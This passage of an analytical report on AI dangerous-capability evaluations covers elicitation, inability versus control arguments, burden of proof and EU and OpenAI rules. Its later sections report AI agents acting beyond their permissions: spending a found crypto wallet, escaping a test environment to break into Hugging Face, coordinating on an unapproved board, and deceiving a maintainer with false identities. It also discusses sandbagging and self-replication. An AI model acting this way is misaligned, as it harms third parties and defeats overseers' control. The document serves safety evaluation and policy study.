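METR also suggests a check on evaluators' discretion. Excluding or rerunning spurious failures should raise the total score or leave it about the same, so METR treats a significant fall as evidence of gaming. It is less clear whether evaluators can detect subtler tampering. Open Philanthropy asked for research on how easily a developer could train a model to do badly on one dangerous-capability test without leaving obvious signs.

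A developer can benefit from a weak test without cheating. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this point in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), although they mostly oppose judging safety by examining models. If a developer built the most powerful hacking software it could around its own model and the combination worked, it would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing something people could use for hacking, and it might have no way to prevent that use. The developer would be better off not finding out, so Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that third parties should lead such tests.

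A developer that withholds the terminal from both the test and the product hasn't misled anyone, because the test describes the product accurately. The wrong lies in withholding from the test something that people will have outside it. An evaluator can prevent that by including the tools that users and thieves could easily obtain, though she doesn't have to include every tool she can imagine.

### What a claim of inability has to show

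Clymer and colleagues compare an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. One could argue that the diamond is safe because the robber is an infant who can't walk. They call this an inability argument, since it holds wherever he is. One could also argue that the diamond is safe because the robber is in jail, which is a control argument, since it holds only while he is confined.

An inability argument for an AI system starts with a red team listing ways users or the system itself could cause a catastrophe if the system had no restrictions, as though the developer had published the weights. The team then designs proxy tasks, safe tasks that the system would have to be able to do to carry out those plans. If the plan is for the system to break into its developer's servers, for example, a proxy task might be to spot weaknesses in a login procedure from a list of relevant information. Next,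 evaluators train the system on human demonstrations of the tasks and test it again. If it still fails, the developer has evidence that the system couldn't carry out the plans.

That evidence rests on further assumptions. The training has to bring out any hidden skill, but it may fail if there are too few demonstrations, or if the system would have solved the task in a way the demonstrators didn't use. A sufficiently advanced system might even resist the training. The system also has to remain incapable throughout the deployment window. The red team has to be roughly as good as real attackers at finding harmful strategies, even though it will almost certainly miss the best scaffold for any given task.

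In the notation used earlier, let K be the class of enablers that someone could realistically supply, and let s(F) be the system's success rate with a set of enablers F drawn from K. If the threshold is t, the inability argument requires

s(F) < t for every F in K.

A test measures s for one F, or for a few. If the system scores 30% with the tested tools and t is 50%, the argument holds only if no other realistic set of tools would add 20 points. In Starace's study, switching the scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score on the harder questions by 28 points.

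Clymer and colleagues propose requiring a margin of safety, meaning that the system must be far from having the dangerous capability. They suggest measuring this margin with easier versions of the task. The margin is small if a system fails at a full cyberattack but completes most of the stages, and large if it fails even the simplest exercise. They consider GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but say it is difficult to rule out that better scaffolds or other modifications will make stronger systems dangerous.

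METR's remaining reason for measuring enhanced performance also concerns this bound. Even if nobody could steal the weights, it is hard to predict how much clever prompting and tools might improve a widely deployed model's performance, because many users will try different approaches.

A developer can reply that it never claimed inability. It can admit that the flaw-finding model would be dangerous with a terminal and argue that users won't be able to give it one. This is a legitimate control argument, and Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on such arguments more as systems improve. They thought any system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous capabilities. In 2024 they also wrote that evaluations strongly suggested the systems of the time couldn't escape to an unmonitored server, but by July 2026 OpenAI's models had broken out of an isolated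 test environment.

But the 75% is still relevant to a control argument, because whether the restrictions are sufficient depends on what the model can do. A red team testing them needs to know what the model would do if one failed, and finding that out requires a test with that restriction removed.

### Almost anything is dangerous with enough help

One argument against counting capabilities whose enablers are missing is that, if evaluators admit every enabler, even the program that forwards messages to a stronger AI system has every absolute capability. The same problem arises with ordinary models. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that a phishing email is usually an ordinary email, perhaps one that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to click on a link. The harm is in the linked web page, which the model that wrote the email has no access to. Any model that can write a convincing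 business email can therefore be used in a phishing attack if someone else supplies the page. They conclude that red teams shouldn't be asking whether a model can be misused, because "the answer is always yes".

Supporters of counting can answer by limiting which enablers an evaluation may assume. METR refers to plausible enhancement, and Clymer and colleagues refer to realistic settings. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend assessing marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do with existing models and other technology. By that measure, the model in their example adds little because other models already write plausible emails, whereas the flaw-finding model adds more because it breaks into servers that a weaker model with the same tools can't break into.

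Marginal risk can understate the danger when each new model is only slightly better than the one before. Each adds little risk, but together they can take attackers from harmless to dangerous. Comparing every new model with a fixed reference point, such as what attackers could do in a given year, would avoid this. What counts as "plausible" also remains a matter of judgement, so two careful evaluators could disagree about whether a $50,000 custom scaffold qualifies and then reach different conclusions about the model.

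### The same score for a safe and an unsafe product

If an evaluation counts capabilities whose enablers are missing, the flaw-finding model scores 75% whether the developer releases it with all three restrictions or none. Someone who saw only that score couldn't tell a product that is useless to an attacker from one that breaks into servers on request. The developer would also have less reason to restrict its product, since the restrictions wouldn't change its score.

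This is a good objection to treating a capability score as a measure of risk, but it is less effective against using the score as one step in a decision. In Shah and colleagues' procedure, a high score leads to safeguards and a test of whether they work, so the three restrictions are counted at that stage. The incentive to restrict the product remains as long as the decision depends on both results.

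Testing only the finished product can also mislead, because a system protected by one fragile filter could get the same score as a system with no dangerous skill. Replying to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) argues that some safety measures belong at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either entirely.

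### When to stop looking

If an evaluation counts whatever a model could do with the best possible help, a developer could spend a year trying to elicit a capability and still not have shown that its model is safe. Someone could always object that a better scaffold might have succeeded.

Under METR's guidelines, evaluators keep finding and fixing failures on the practice tasks until they have removed every spurious one. They must also have either dealt with all the major types of failure, or dealt with the five most important causes and found that new types keep appearing. After the final test, they declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that their safety margin is large enough to cover further elicitation. METR would like someone to check these declarations later, by having another team try to beat the score or by comparing the forecast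 with what the model later does.

The number five is a convention, so meeting this rule allows evaluators to stop but does not show that the model has no further capability to elicit. Evaluators could instead track how quickly the gains shrink. Suppose a model scores 40% before elicitation, then 56%, 64% and 68% after one, two and three weeks. The gains are 16, 8 and 4 points. If the gains keep halving each week, the remaining ones (2 + 1 + 0.5 + …) will total 4 points, and the score will never exceed 72%. An evaluator with a threshold of 80% could therefore stop after the third week.

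A new technique can start a new series of gains, as step-by-step reasoning did. Open Philanthropy listed the returns to further effort, and how they differ between kinds of model, among its open questions. It asked for reliable upper bounds on performance "within available budgets", a more modest aim than finding the best possible performance. A developer could reasonably publish the budget with the result, because a score of 30% is more reassuring after two months of work than after two days.

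### Managing the surroundings directly

If the danger depends on a terminal, a regulator could control terminals instead of restricting the model. Narayanan and Kapoor favour this general approach. They note that the best defences against phishing are email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which work whether a person or a model wrote the email. In a later guide in AI as Normal Technology, they describe a long causal chain between improvements in AI and their effects on society, and say that benefits and risks arise when AI is deployed.

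Stix and colleagues developed a version of this approach in 2025 for loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Their framework sets aside intrinsic factors, such as capabilities, and focuses on the extrinsic factors of deployment context, affordances and permissions. They say that a framework built on capabilities "would be intuitive and ideal", but researchers disagree about which capabilities a system would need to cause a loss of control, what smaller skills make up each one, and how much of each would be dangerous. There is also no agreed way to combine them, for instance when a system is fairly good at both deception and hacking. Policymakers who waited for these questions to be settled would have nothing to act on in the meantime.

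A water company that wants the flaw-finding model to check the software for its pumps could apply the framework as follows.

It would start with the deployment context, meaning where the system operates and what it does there. Stix and colleagues contrast a military system that transcribes old documents with one that helps select targets. A context is high-stakes if a malfunction would have severe effects and could spread before anyone had time to respond. They give critical infrastructure, the military and AI research as examples, and would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons. The water company's pumps are critical infrastructure, but reading their code is much safer than running them. The company should still check whether an error could spread to connected systems.

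Next, the company asks whether the job requires each affordance, what actions it would make possible, and what harm those actions could do. The model needs a copy of the code and may need a terminal to test suspected flaws, but it doesn't need a connection to the pumps.

Permissions limit what the model may do with the affordances it gets. The company could let it read and run the copy but not change the software on the live system. Stix and colleagues apply the principle of least privilege and recommend weighing the benefit of each further permission against the human oversight it removes. A system with permission to run any code can run it without its user knowing. They also recommend that companies review all these choices at set intervals and whenever the risk changes.

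A company can do all of this now, without settling what the model is capable of. Stix and colleagues name two limits of the framework. Restrictions make a system less useful, so companies and governments will be under pressure to relax them as systems improve. A more advanced system might also persuade people to relax them, or find its own way around them. A third limit is that only whoever controls the deployment can impose the restrictions, so the framework can do little about a thief who runs the model elsewhere.

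More fundamentally, the framework needs the information it was meant to do without. The company is supposed to consider every action that a terminal would make possible, but those actions depend on which model is using the terminal. In the earlier comparison on unpublished flaws, a security toolkit helped a strong model far more than a weak one. The company can't tell which kind of model it has until somebody tests it with the toolkit connected. So the company still needs to measure a capability, even though managing the model's surroundings is a sensible way to respond to it.

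### Is the dispute about a word?

Ana and Ben, two evaluators, have read the same test results. They agree that the flaw-finding model is useless to an attacker as deployed, and that it breaks into 75% of the servers when the filter is off and the tools are connected. They also agree on its scores under every arrangement in between. But Ana says the model can break into servers, and Ben says it can't.

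The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it. His main example comes from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. Everybody agrees about how the man and the squirrel moved, but they can still disagree about whether the man went round the squirrel. He did if "going round" means passing to the north of it, then the east, the south and the west, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left.

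Chalmers suggests testing whether a dispute is verbal by banning the disputed word and seeing whether the parties can still state something they disagree about. When each side has its own definition, they can replace the word with two new ones. Let capability₁ be what the system can do as deployed, and capability₂ what it could do with a terminal, internet access and no filter. Ana and Ben agree that the model has the capability₂ to break into servers but lacks the capability₁. If they have nothing else to argue about, their dispute was verbal. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, says that the right response to a merely verbal philosophical dispute is to declare it over.

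Ana and Ben can't quite do that, because the developer promised stronger safeguards for any model that "can break into servers", and somebody has to decide whether this means capability₁ or capability₂. Chalmers points out that the meaning of a word can have serious consequences when it appears in a law, a contract or a promise. Further experiments on the model won't settle the question, which depends on what the developer meant and what the public could reasonably take the promise to mean. The developer could avoid the problem in future by leaving out "can" and stating the test conditions.

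Rewriting the promise would settle whether this model triggers it. But Ana might still think the developer should limit how many employees are allowed to copy the weights before it releases the product, while Ben might think that would waste money. They can state this disagreement without using the words "capability" or "can", so no definition of those words would resolve it.

Chalmers notes that people who argue about whether Pluto is a planet may also disagree about whether to respect tradition, but tradition bears on Pluto only through what the word "planet" should mean. Similarly, Ana may call the model capable only because the promise requires safeguards for any model called capable. Their original dispute would then be verbal after all, though they would also have a real dispute about safeguards. In either case, they would do better to argue about the safeguards.

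### Which facts should trigger which duties

Ana and Ben have a list of conditional facts about how often the model would succeed with certain enablers. They need to decide which of these facts should oblige the developer to act. The same fact need not trigger every duty, because different people will supply the enablers.

| Decision | Whose actions matter | Missing enablers to assume |
|---|---|---|
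| How closely to guard the weights | Thieves | Any tools they could connect, with the filter off |
| Whether to publish the weights | Anyone, for years to come | The same, plus further training and tools that don't exist yet |
| How to restrict the hosted product | Users | Tools on their own computers, and ways past the filter |
| Whether to add a terminal to the product | Users after the update | The same, plus the terminal |

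Ana's view is easiest to defend in the first two rows, where the product's restrictions have no effect. Ben's is easier to defend in the third row, because a user of the hosted product can't connect the model directly to a network. But a user can still run the model's code by hand, so even in that row Ben has to count something that the product lacks.

Ana and Ben may also disagree about how to weigh mistakes. If a duty applies too easily to capabilities whose enablers are missing, developers will spend money on safeguards for dangers that never arise, and people will lose access to useful products. If it applies only when the enablers are present, some safeguards will arrive too late. They could agree on the probability of each mistake and still differ over how many unnecessary safeguards are worth accepting to avoid one late one. Testing the model more thoroughly can't resolve that disagreement,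 because it is about values.

### Who has to prove what when conditions change

Six months after release, the developer wants to add a terminal to the product. One test suggests that the new version would help attackers, and another suggests that it wouldn't. The decision therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. The developer can't add the terminal if it has to show that the change is safe, but it can if critics have to show that the change is dangerous.

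Clymer and colleagues say the developer must first argue that the system is safe. Extending the deployment window requires a reassessment, and auditors should keep checking whether the original argument still holds and revoke the certification if it doesn't. They also want independent experts to present a "risk case" for the opposite conclusion, so that the evaluators hear both sides. Sharkey and colleagues' proposal to audit changes in affordances has a similar effect, because the terminal would need approval first.

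This arrangement is reasonable when the developer makes the change, because the developer chooses the timing, profits from the update, and has the unfiltered model, which critics usually lack. Open Philanthropy reports that outside evaluators already struggle to get enough access, and expects tighter security to make access harder to get. If critics had to prove that the terminal was dangerous, the developer could win by refusing to let them test it.

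But it would be unreasonable to require the developer to prove that no enabler will ever make its model dangerous. No amount of testing could show this, so requiring it would amount to a ban. Whoever sets the burden of proof must also say which enablers the proof has to cover.

Responsibility is harder to assign for changes that the developer didn't make. Another company might publish a free hacking toolkit that works well with the flaw-finding model. Nobody proposed this change to an auditor, and the developer's product hasn't changed. The developer is still best placed to retest the model and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw it. For this reason, Clymer and colleagues allow a developer to rely on monitoring progress in scaffolds, but only if the weights are secure. Once the weights are public, the developer can't restrict or withdraw the model, even if it learns about the toolkit immediately.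 A developer that wants to publish weights therefore has to meet its burden of proof beforehand, with a margin wide enough to cover tools that nobody has built yet.

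## What if the system can obtain the missing enabler itself?

The prison governor had to guess whether a visitor or a careless guard might leave the lock-picker a piece of wire. Suppose the lock-picker's bed has springs, and she knows how to bend one into a pick. She has no pick tonight, but whether she gets one now depends mostly on her rather than on someone else's carelessness.

The flaw-finding model is in a similar position when it can run code and only software keeps it off the internet. The connection is still a contingent opportunity, because it is outside the model. But if the model breaks through that software, it gets the connection through its own skill, and calling that luck would be misleading.

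A defender of the contrast between potentiality and opportunity can reply that an opportunity is still needed, only one step earlier. The lock-picker has an iterated potentiality to escape, but she needs the springs, just as the model needs a flaw in the barrier. A duplicate of her in a cell with a concrete bench would have no springs and would stay there. This reply is sound, and we can still distinguish what is inside the system from what is outside it. But it is a mistake to estimate whether an enabler will turn up by looking only at the people who might supply it, because the system may obtain it itself.

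An evaluator has two ways to find out how much luck helped a system get an enabler. She can put another system in the same surroundings. If only one of them regularly gets the enabler, the surroundings can't explain the difference. She can also close the route the first system used and see whether it finds another.

Apollo Research's notion of reachable capability covers this case because it includes whatever a system could do with affordances it could eventually obtain. Sharkey and colleagues add that systems with extensive absolute capabilities are more likely to be able to copy themselves out of their developer's computers. A more skilled system can therefore obtain more enablers and do more with each. But the definition of reachable capability includes no probability or time limit. A system that would get online once in 10,000 tries has the same reachable capabilities as one that would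 get online every time, although anyone deciding on safeguards needs to distinguish between them.

### Taking, persuading and going without

A system can obtain some enablers by its own skill, such as free software, a password left in public, a connection behind a weak barrier, and sometimes money. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a model in its GPT-5.6 Sol family had found a cryptocurrency wallet during a test in June and used it to buy something its task required. According to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, the testers had not supplied the wallet, and OpenAI identified the incident only in September. In its written reasoning, the model had considered whether it had permission and concluded that it could use the wallet's details because it had found them in public.

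The model obtained the money but not permission to spend it, which only someone with the authority could give. A system can gain an affordance by taking the access that usually comes with permission, but it still lacks the permission.

Other enablers have to come from a person, who might approve a software change, open an account or lift a restriction. Whether the system gets them depends on how persuasive it is, the judgement of the people it asks, and how many people it can ask. If one person in 1,000 would agree, a system that asks 1,000 people separately has a 63% chance of finding at least one. Stix and colleagues recommend preparing for future systems that manipulate poorly informed users into granting further affordances or permissions.

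A system may also get a go-ahead from another AI system. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's account of the July break-in, describes an agent that planned to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused because it recognised that this was unauthorised. Another agent, which had no authority to give permission, then told it to proceed and gave it a six-minute deadline.

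Some enablers are unavailable to a system because nobody it interacts with can supply them. As CSIS points out, a model may explain uranium enrichment, but it can't give an ordinary user centrifuges, fissile material or the authority of a state. Even a very persuasive chatbot couldn't get these from the user, who doesn't have them. But the same model used in a government's enrichment programme would be talking to people who have centrifuges.

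### A small chance, many times over

Suppose a company uses the flaw-finding model as a programming assistant that can run code but has no internet access. In 5% of runs, the model tries to get a connection. It succeeds in 10% of those tries, and once connected it completes an attack on a live server in 80% of cases. The chance of an attack in any one run is

0.05 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.004,

or 0.4%, which is one run in 250. Over 1,000 independent runs, the chance of at least one attack is

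1 − (1 − 0.004)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98.

An evaluator could easily miss this. If she watches 100 runs, she has a 67% chance of seeing no successful attacks. She would need about 750 runs without one before she could be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.4%. She could save time by connecting the model to the internet herself, but then she would measure only the 80%, not how often the model would get connected on its own.

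### Whether it tries

The 5% is a propensity. The other two numbers describe what happens when the model tries, so they belong to its capability.

A capability test can't measure the 5% attempt rate, because evaluators deliberately remove its effect by telling the model to attempt the task and fixing any refusals. Harding and Sharadin's method would discard the runs without an attempt and score this model at 0.10 × 0.80, or 8%, whether it tried in half of its runs or in one in a million.

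The 8% is the right number when a person orders the attack. A thief who tells the stolen model to break out on every run needs fewer than 50 runs to reach the same 98%. But the company with the programming assistant is worried about what the model does when nobody has asked for an attack, so it also needs the 5%.

Because the three numbers are multiplied together, the company can reduce the risk by lowering any of them. Training that cuts the rate of attempts from 5% to 0.5% helps as much as a better barrier that cuts the success rate from 10% to 1%. Either one lowers the chance of an attack in 1,000 runs from 98% to 33%. Heavier use can cancel the gain, since the chance is back at 98% over 10,000 runs.

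To estimate the rate of attempts, evaluators have to give the model ordinary work, leave it alone, and count how often it looks for something it wasn't given. The result will depend heavily on the work. In its *Incident Report* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sees good reason to think that near-impossible tasks push models towards transgressive solutions. OpenAI found that agents using an exceptionally large amount of reasoning were the main drivers of the July break-in. Instructions probably matter too. In an October 2026 experiment, agents given an impossible task and told never to give up sent 487 messages to another organisation's staff, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a Russian blog post based on BleepingComputer's reporting.

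So a rate of 5% on routine programming might be much higher on a task with no solution. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also notes that models can sometimes distinguish a test from real use. If a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, the estimate would be too low.

### When one run helps or hinders the next

The 98% figure depends on the runs being independent. If a shared factor affects their outcomes, the figure may be very different.

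Suppose every run faces the same barrier, and the 10% is the chance that this barrier has a flaw the model can use. Every try succeeds if there is a flaw and fails if there isn't. The average chance of an attack is still 0.4% per run, but there is a 90% chance that no attack will happen, however many runs the company allows.

Suppose instead that each run faces a different barrier, but the first run to get a connection leaves it open for the rest. The first connection takes about 200 runs on average, because 0.5% of runs obtain one on their own. Of the remaining 800 or so runs, the 5% that look for a connection will find one already open, and 80% of those will complete the attack.

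| How the 1,000 runs are related | Chance of at least one attack | Average number of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 98% | 4 |
| All face the same barrier | 10% | 4 |
| Each can use what an earlier run obtained | 99% | Over 30 |

If a single attack would be a catastrophe, the company should look mainly at the chance of at least one attack, which hardly changes when runs share what they find. But if the harm grows with each attack, sharing makes it about eight times worse.

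The two kinds of dependence also call for different tests. A few determined attempts will reveal most of what an evaluator can learn when every run faces the same barrier. But if runs can help one another, an evaluator who resets everything after each run will underestimate what the system can do in a deployment without resets.

### Systems that copy themselves

A system that copies itself to other computers and keeps the copies running could be hard to shut down. To replicate this way, it needs its own weights, computers to run them on, and usually money to pay for the computers. Nearly everything it needs is an enabler, so studies of self-replication are largely studies of which enablers a system can get.

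In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University claimed that two openly available models had crossed a "red line" by replicating themselves. They had given each model a scaffold and access to the files it needed to copy. Sceptics objected that a system at large would also have to escape from its developer, find resources and avoid being shut down. Much of this dispute was about enablers. The experiment was good evidence that, in that setting, the models had the contextual capability to make a working copy once they had the files and software. It provided little evidence about whether they could get the same access from behind a company's security.

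AISI's benchmark RepliBench (2025) tests some of the missing steps. Its 20 evaluations include tasks such as passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of the evaluations, the best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5%, but by the summer of 2025 two models had exceeded 60%. Because these tasks require the system to obtain the enabler, evaluators can directly measure part of its reachable capability. However, AISI cautions that the tasks are simplified and that success on them doesn't guarantee success in a real setting.

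The models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on new computers and keeping their access. Scores on separate tasks can overstate a model's chance of completing the whole sequence. A model with a 60% chance at each of four stages would complete all four only 13% of the time, and it would also have to avoid detection throughout. The scores also don't measure how likely models are to attempt replication on their own. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes AISI as saying that there was "not yet evidence" of models attempting to replicate spontaneously.

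Those results are over a year old, and newer models do much better on at least one laboratory test. In May 2026, Palisade Research reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed a self-replication task in 81% of attempts, up from 6% for Claude Opus 4. Both models took the same test, so the test environment is unlikely to explain the difference. But according to Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian summary of TechCrunch's reporting, copies outside the laboratory would still need lasting access to powerful servers. Renting such servers usually requires a means of payment and sometimes proof of identity.

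Depending on where it starts, a system might not have to rent hardware. Matthew Gray, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told TechCrunch that unauthorised copying may be more feasible inside an environment already built to run powerful models. An AI company's own servers are such an environment. A system running there may be able to get suitable hardware by using its own skill to break through a software barrier, while the same system on a customer's laptop may have to buy the hardware.

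A change in the system can have the same effect. Large models need data-centre hardware, but Anthropic has studied whether small ones could spread between poorly secured household devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes. *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times on results Anthropic published on October 12, 2026, describes models with fewer than 30 billion parameters that could do many of the steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. More capable models, including GLM-5.2, completed it, but only in simplified tests where the researchers had removed some security steps.

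The researchers had therefore given the models part of what they would otherwise have had to obtain themselves. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* adds that a nine-billion-parameter model ran on eight of the nine types of hardware tested, but that the experiments didn't show a fully autonomous system spreading across real household devices. Anthropic expects small models to be able to replicate without help by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. This extrapolation suggests that payment and identity checks may not remain a barrier for every model.

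### AISI's 122 runs

In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network 122 times across seven models. It deliberately gave the models internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

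No agent escaped from the test environment. The agents had an internet connection from the start as part of their contextual capabilities, so the case doesn't show that they could have obtained one. They did set up online accounts for themselves, but they failed to get a person's approval. That failure is only mildly reassuring, because AISI says that in several cases the agents came close and stopping them depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

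Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 therefore acted out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in one of its 35 (3%), while the other five models didn't do so in any of their 44. The overall rate of 8% is not a good estimate for any of these models. All of them took the same challenge, so the difference suggests that the model mattered as well as the permissive conditions.

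The 21% shouldn't be used in the calculation above as Mythos 5's rate of attempts, because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and later agents reused accounts and other material that an earlier one had left. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it had to go beyond its remit to solve the challenge, although agents misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI says that it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other settings, or how far the agents understood that their targets were real. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece from October 2026, rightly warns against reading the numbers as a failure rate for products on sale.

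The episode does show that the propensity is above zero under these conditions. The agents had no instructions about whether to deceive anyone, because AISI had thought a prohibition unnecessary for models with alignment training.

### OpenAI's agents

The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in the same month had started with less access. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards and let them use an internal service for installing software, but it had not given them internet access or a way to contact one another. They obtained both. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that the agents coordinated over several days on a shared message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 agents took part, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026).

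Internet access was therefore one of these agents' reachable capabilities, though not one of their contextual capabilities when the test began. Luck is a poor explanation, because OpenAI had unintentionally tested what happened when the agents' surroundings changed. Earlier in July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, OpenAI rebuilt the software service and tightened access to it, but the agents got back online by a new route within days.

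They also show how much more runs can achieve when they help each other. OpenAI says that agents meant to work separately shared discoveries and continued one another's work, which took them well beyond what any one of them might have achieved alone. An evaluator who had tested a single isolated agent could have correctly concluded that it was unlikely to break into another company, and still have badly misjudged what roughly 700 of them could do together.

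The agents' persistence also depended on the task. The evaluation had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed with one another. If the agents had worked only on solvable problems, they might have tried much less often, so even a very accurate measurement of their propensity on easier work could have missed the danger.

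Similar-looking incidents at other companies that summer are weaker evidence about reachable capability. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta traced theirs to misconfigured test environments left connected to the internet. Because the models had internet access by accident, these incidents show what they would do with it, but not whether they could have obtained it themselves.

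## What do current rules and company frameworks count?

The promise about any model that "can break into servers" named no test conditions, so Ana and Ben could read it in two ways. Most actual rules and company policies make clear whether evaluators should switch off refusals and what kind of attacker they should imagine. Some also cover which tools to connect.

### The European Union's code

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet those duties.

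Appendix 3.2 of the chapter requires providers to elicit a model's capabilities with state-of-the-art techniques, such as giving it more computation, better scaffolding, more tools and further training. Providers must minimise the risk of eliciting too little and the risk that the model deceives its evaluators, for instance by doing badly on purpose.

The appendix also sets two minimums. Evaluators must match the elicitation abilities of the misusers in the relevant risk scenario, and they must match the model's expected use, for instance by giving it equivalent tools. Expected use includes products that the provider is only considering. It also includes the ways people already use similar models, if the provider knows about them and can't rule out that its own model will be used the same way.

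The developer of the flaw-finding model plans a chatbot with no terminal, so a test that matched the planned product wouldn't include one. But the evaluator has to connect a terminal if one of the developer's risk scenarios involves criminals who get past the filter and run the model's code on their own computers. She also has to connect one if other companies build similar models into programming assistants and the developer can't rule out that use. The developer has to meet both minimums and can't choose the easier one.

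However, the developer writes the scenarios. If those scenarios involve only amateurs, the first minimum covers only what amateurs could do, though the general requirement of state-of-the-art elicitation still applies. Neither minimum mentions enablers that a model might obtain by its own skill, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. An evaluator could include such enablers through a scenario about loss of control, a risk that every provider following the Code must assess.

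Evaluators have to test with safeguards off and on. To measure capability, they get access to the version of the model with the fewest safety mitigations, and a budget for fixing software bugs and refusals that would artificially lower the score. Samwald and colleagues give 20 business days as an example of enough time for testing most risks. Evaluators also have to attack the safeguards, to an extent that depends on how much the case for release relies on them. The provider then has to send the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, a report comparing the risk with mitigations in place to the risk with the model fully elicited. For the flaw-finding model, the report would include the 75% and an explanation of why its users can't reach it.

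The report must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the case for release would no longer hold. For the flaw-finding model, one such condition would be a software update that gives it access to a terminal.

### Tool use and tool access

Appendix 1.3 treats capabilities, propensities and affordances as separate sources of risk. It lists 14 capabilities, including offensive cyber skills, long-term planning and the ability to use tools. It also lists 10 propensities and 13 "affordances and other systemic risk sources". Access to tools, including other AI systems, is in this last group, so the ability to use a tool is a capability and access to it is an affordance. With all three restrictions on, the flaw-finding model can use tools but has no access to them. The program that forwards messages to a stronger system has an affordance and hardly any capability, which seems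 right.

The Code classifies a lack of reliable performance as a propensity, whereas for Harding and Sharadin a capability requires reliable success. The third list mixes tools with things as different as the number of users and how easily someone could steal the model.

The separation matters when a provider sets its thresholds, which the Code calls systemic risk tiers. For the four risks that every provider must assess, the provider must define the tiers in terms of model capabilities and may add propensities, risk estimates or other measures. If the tiers are defined only by capabilities, connecting a model to the internet doesn't by itself move it to a higher tier. But the connection can make the overall risk unacceptable, and a provider may decide that a change in affordances triggers a lighter round of testing.

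But the line between capability and affordance is less clear in testing, because one of the minimums for testing depends on how the provider plans to use the model. Two companies could have identical models, one for a chatbot and the other for a programming assistant. If both did only the testing that expected use required, the programming company would give the model a terminal and the chatbot company might not, so they could report different capabilities for the same weights. The minimum based on misusers narrows this gap if both companies assume similar misusers.

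Providers must also leave a safety margin in case elicitation was weak, capabilities later improve, or someone gets around the safeguards. The Code doesn't set the size of the margin.

### A voluntary code under a binding law

The Code is still voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the Code can show they comply with the AI Act by following it, which gives them less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods. Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta isn't on the Commission's list.

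The underlying duties bind signatories and non-signatories alike. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Appendix 3.2 is not itself law, but a company that ignores it loses its easiest way of showing that it obeyed the Act. Even following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

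Few companies are likely to face these duties. The experts who led the drafting assumed about 5 to 15, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*.

### Tools inside OpenAI's thresholds

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

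Some of OpenAI's definitions assume enablers. A model is High for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, so a person has to provide the laboratory and do the physical work. It can reach Critical if it "can be connected to tools and equipment" that let it make the threat without human intervention. The equipment doesn't have to be connected yet, so a model in a data centre with no laboratory attached could meet this definition. OpenAI doesn't specify how expensive or rare the equipment may be, so two evaluators could disagree about whether a model is Critical if it would succeed only in a robotic laboratory costing $100 million.

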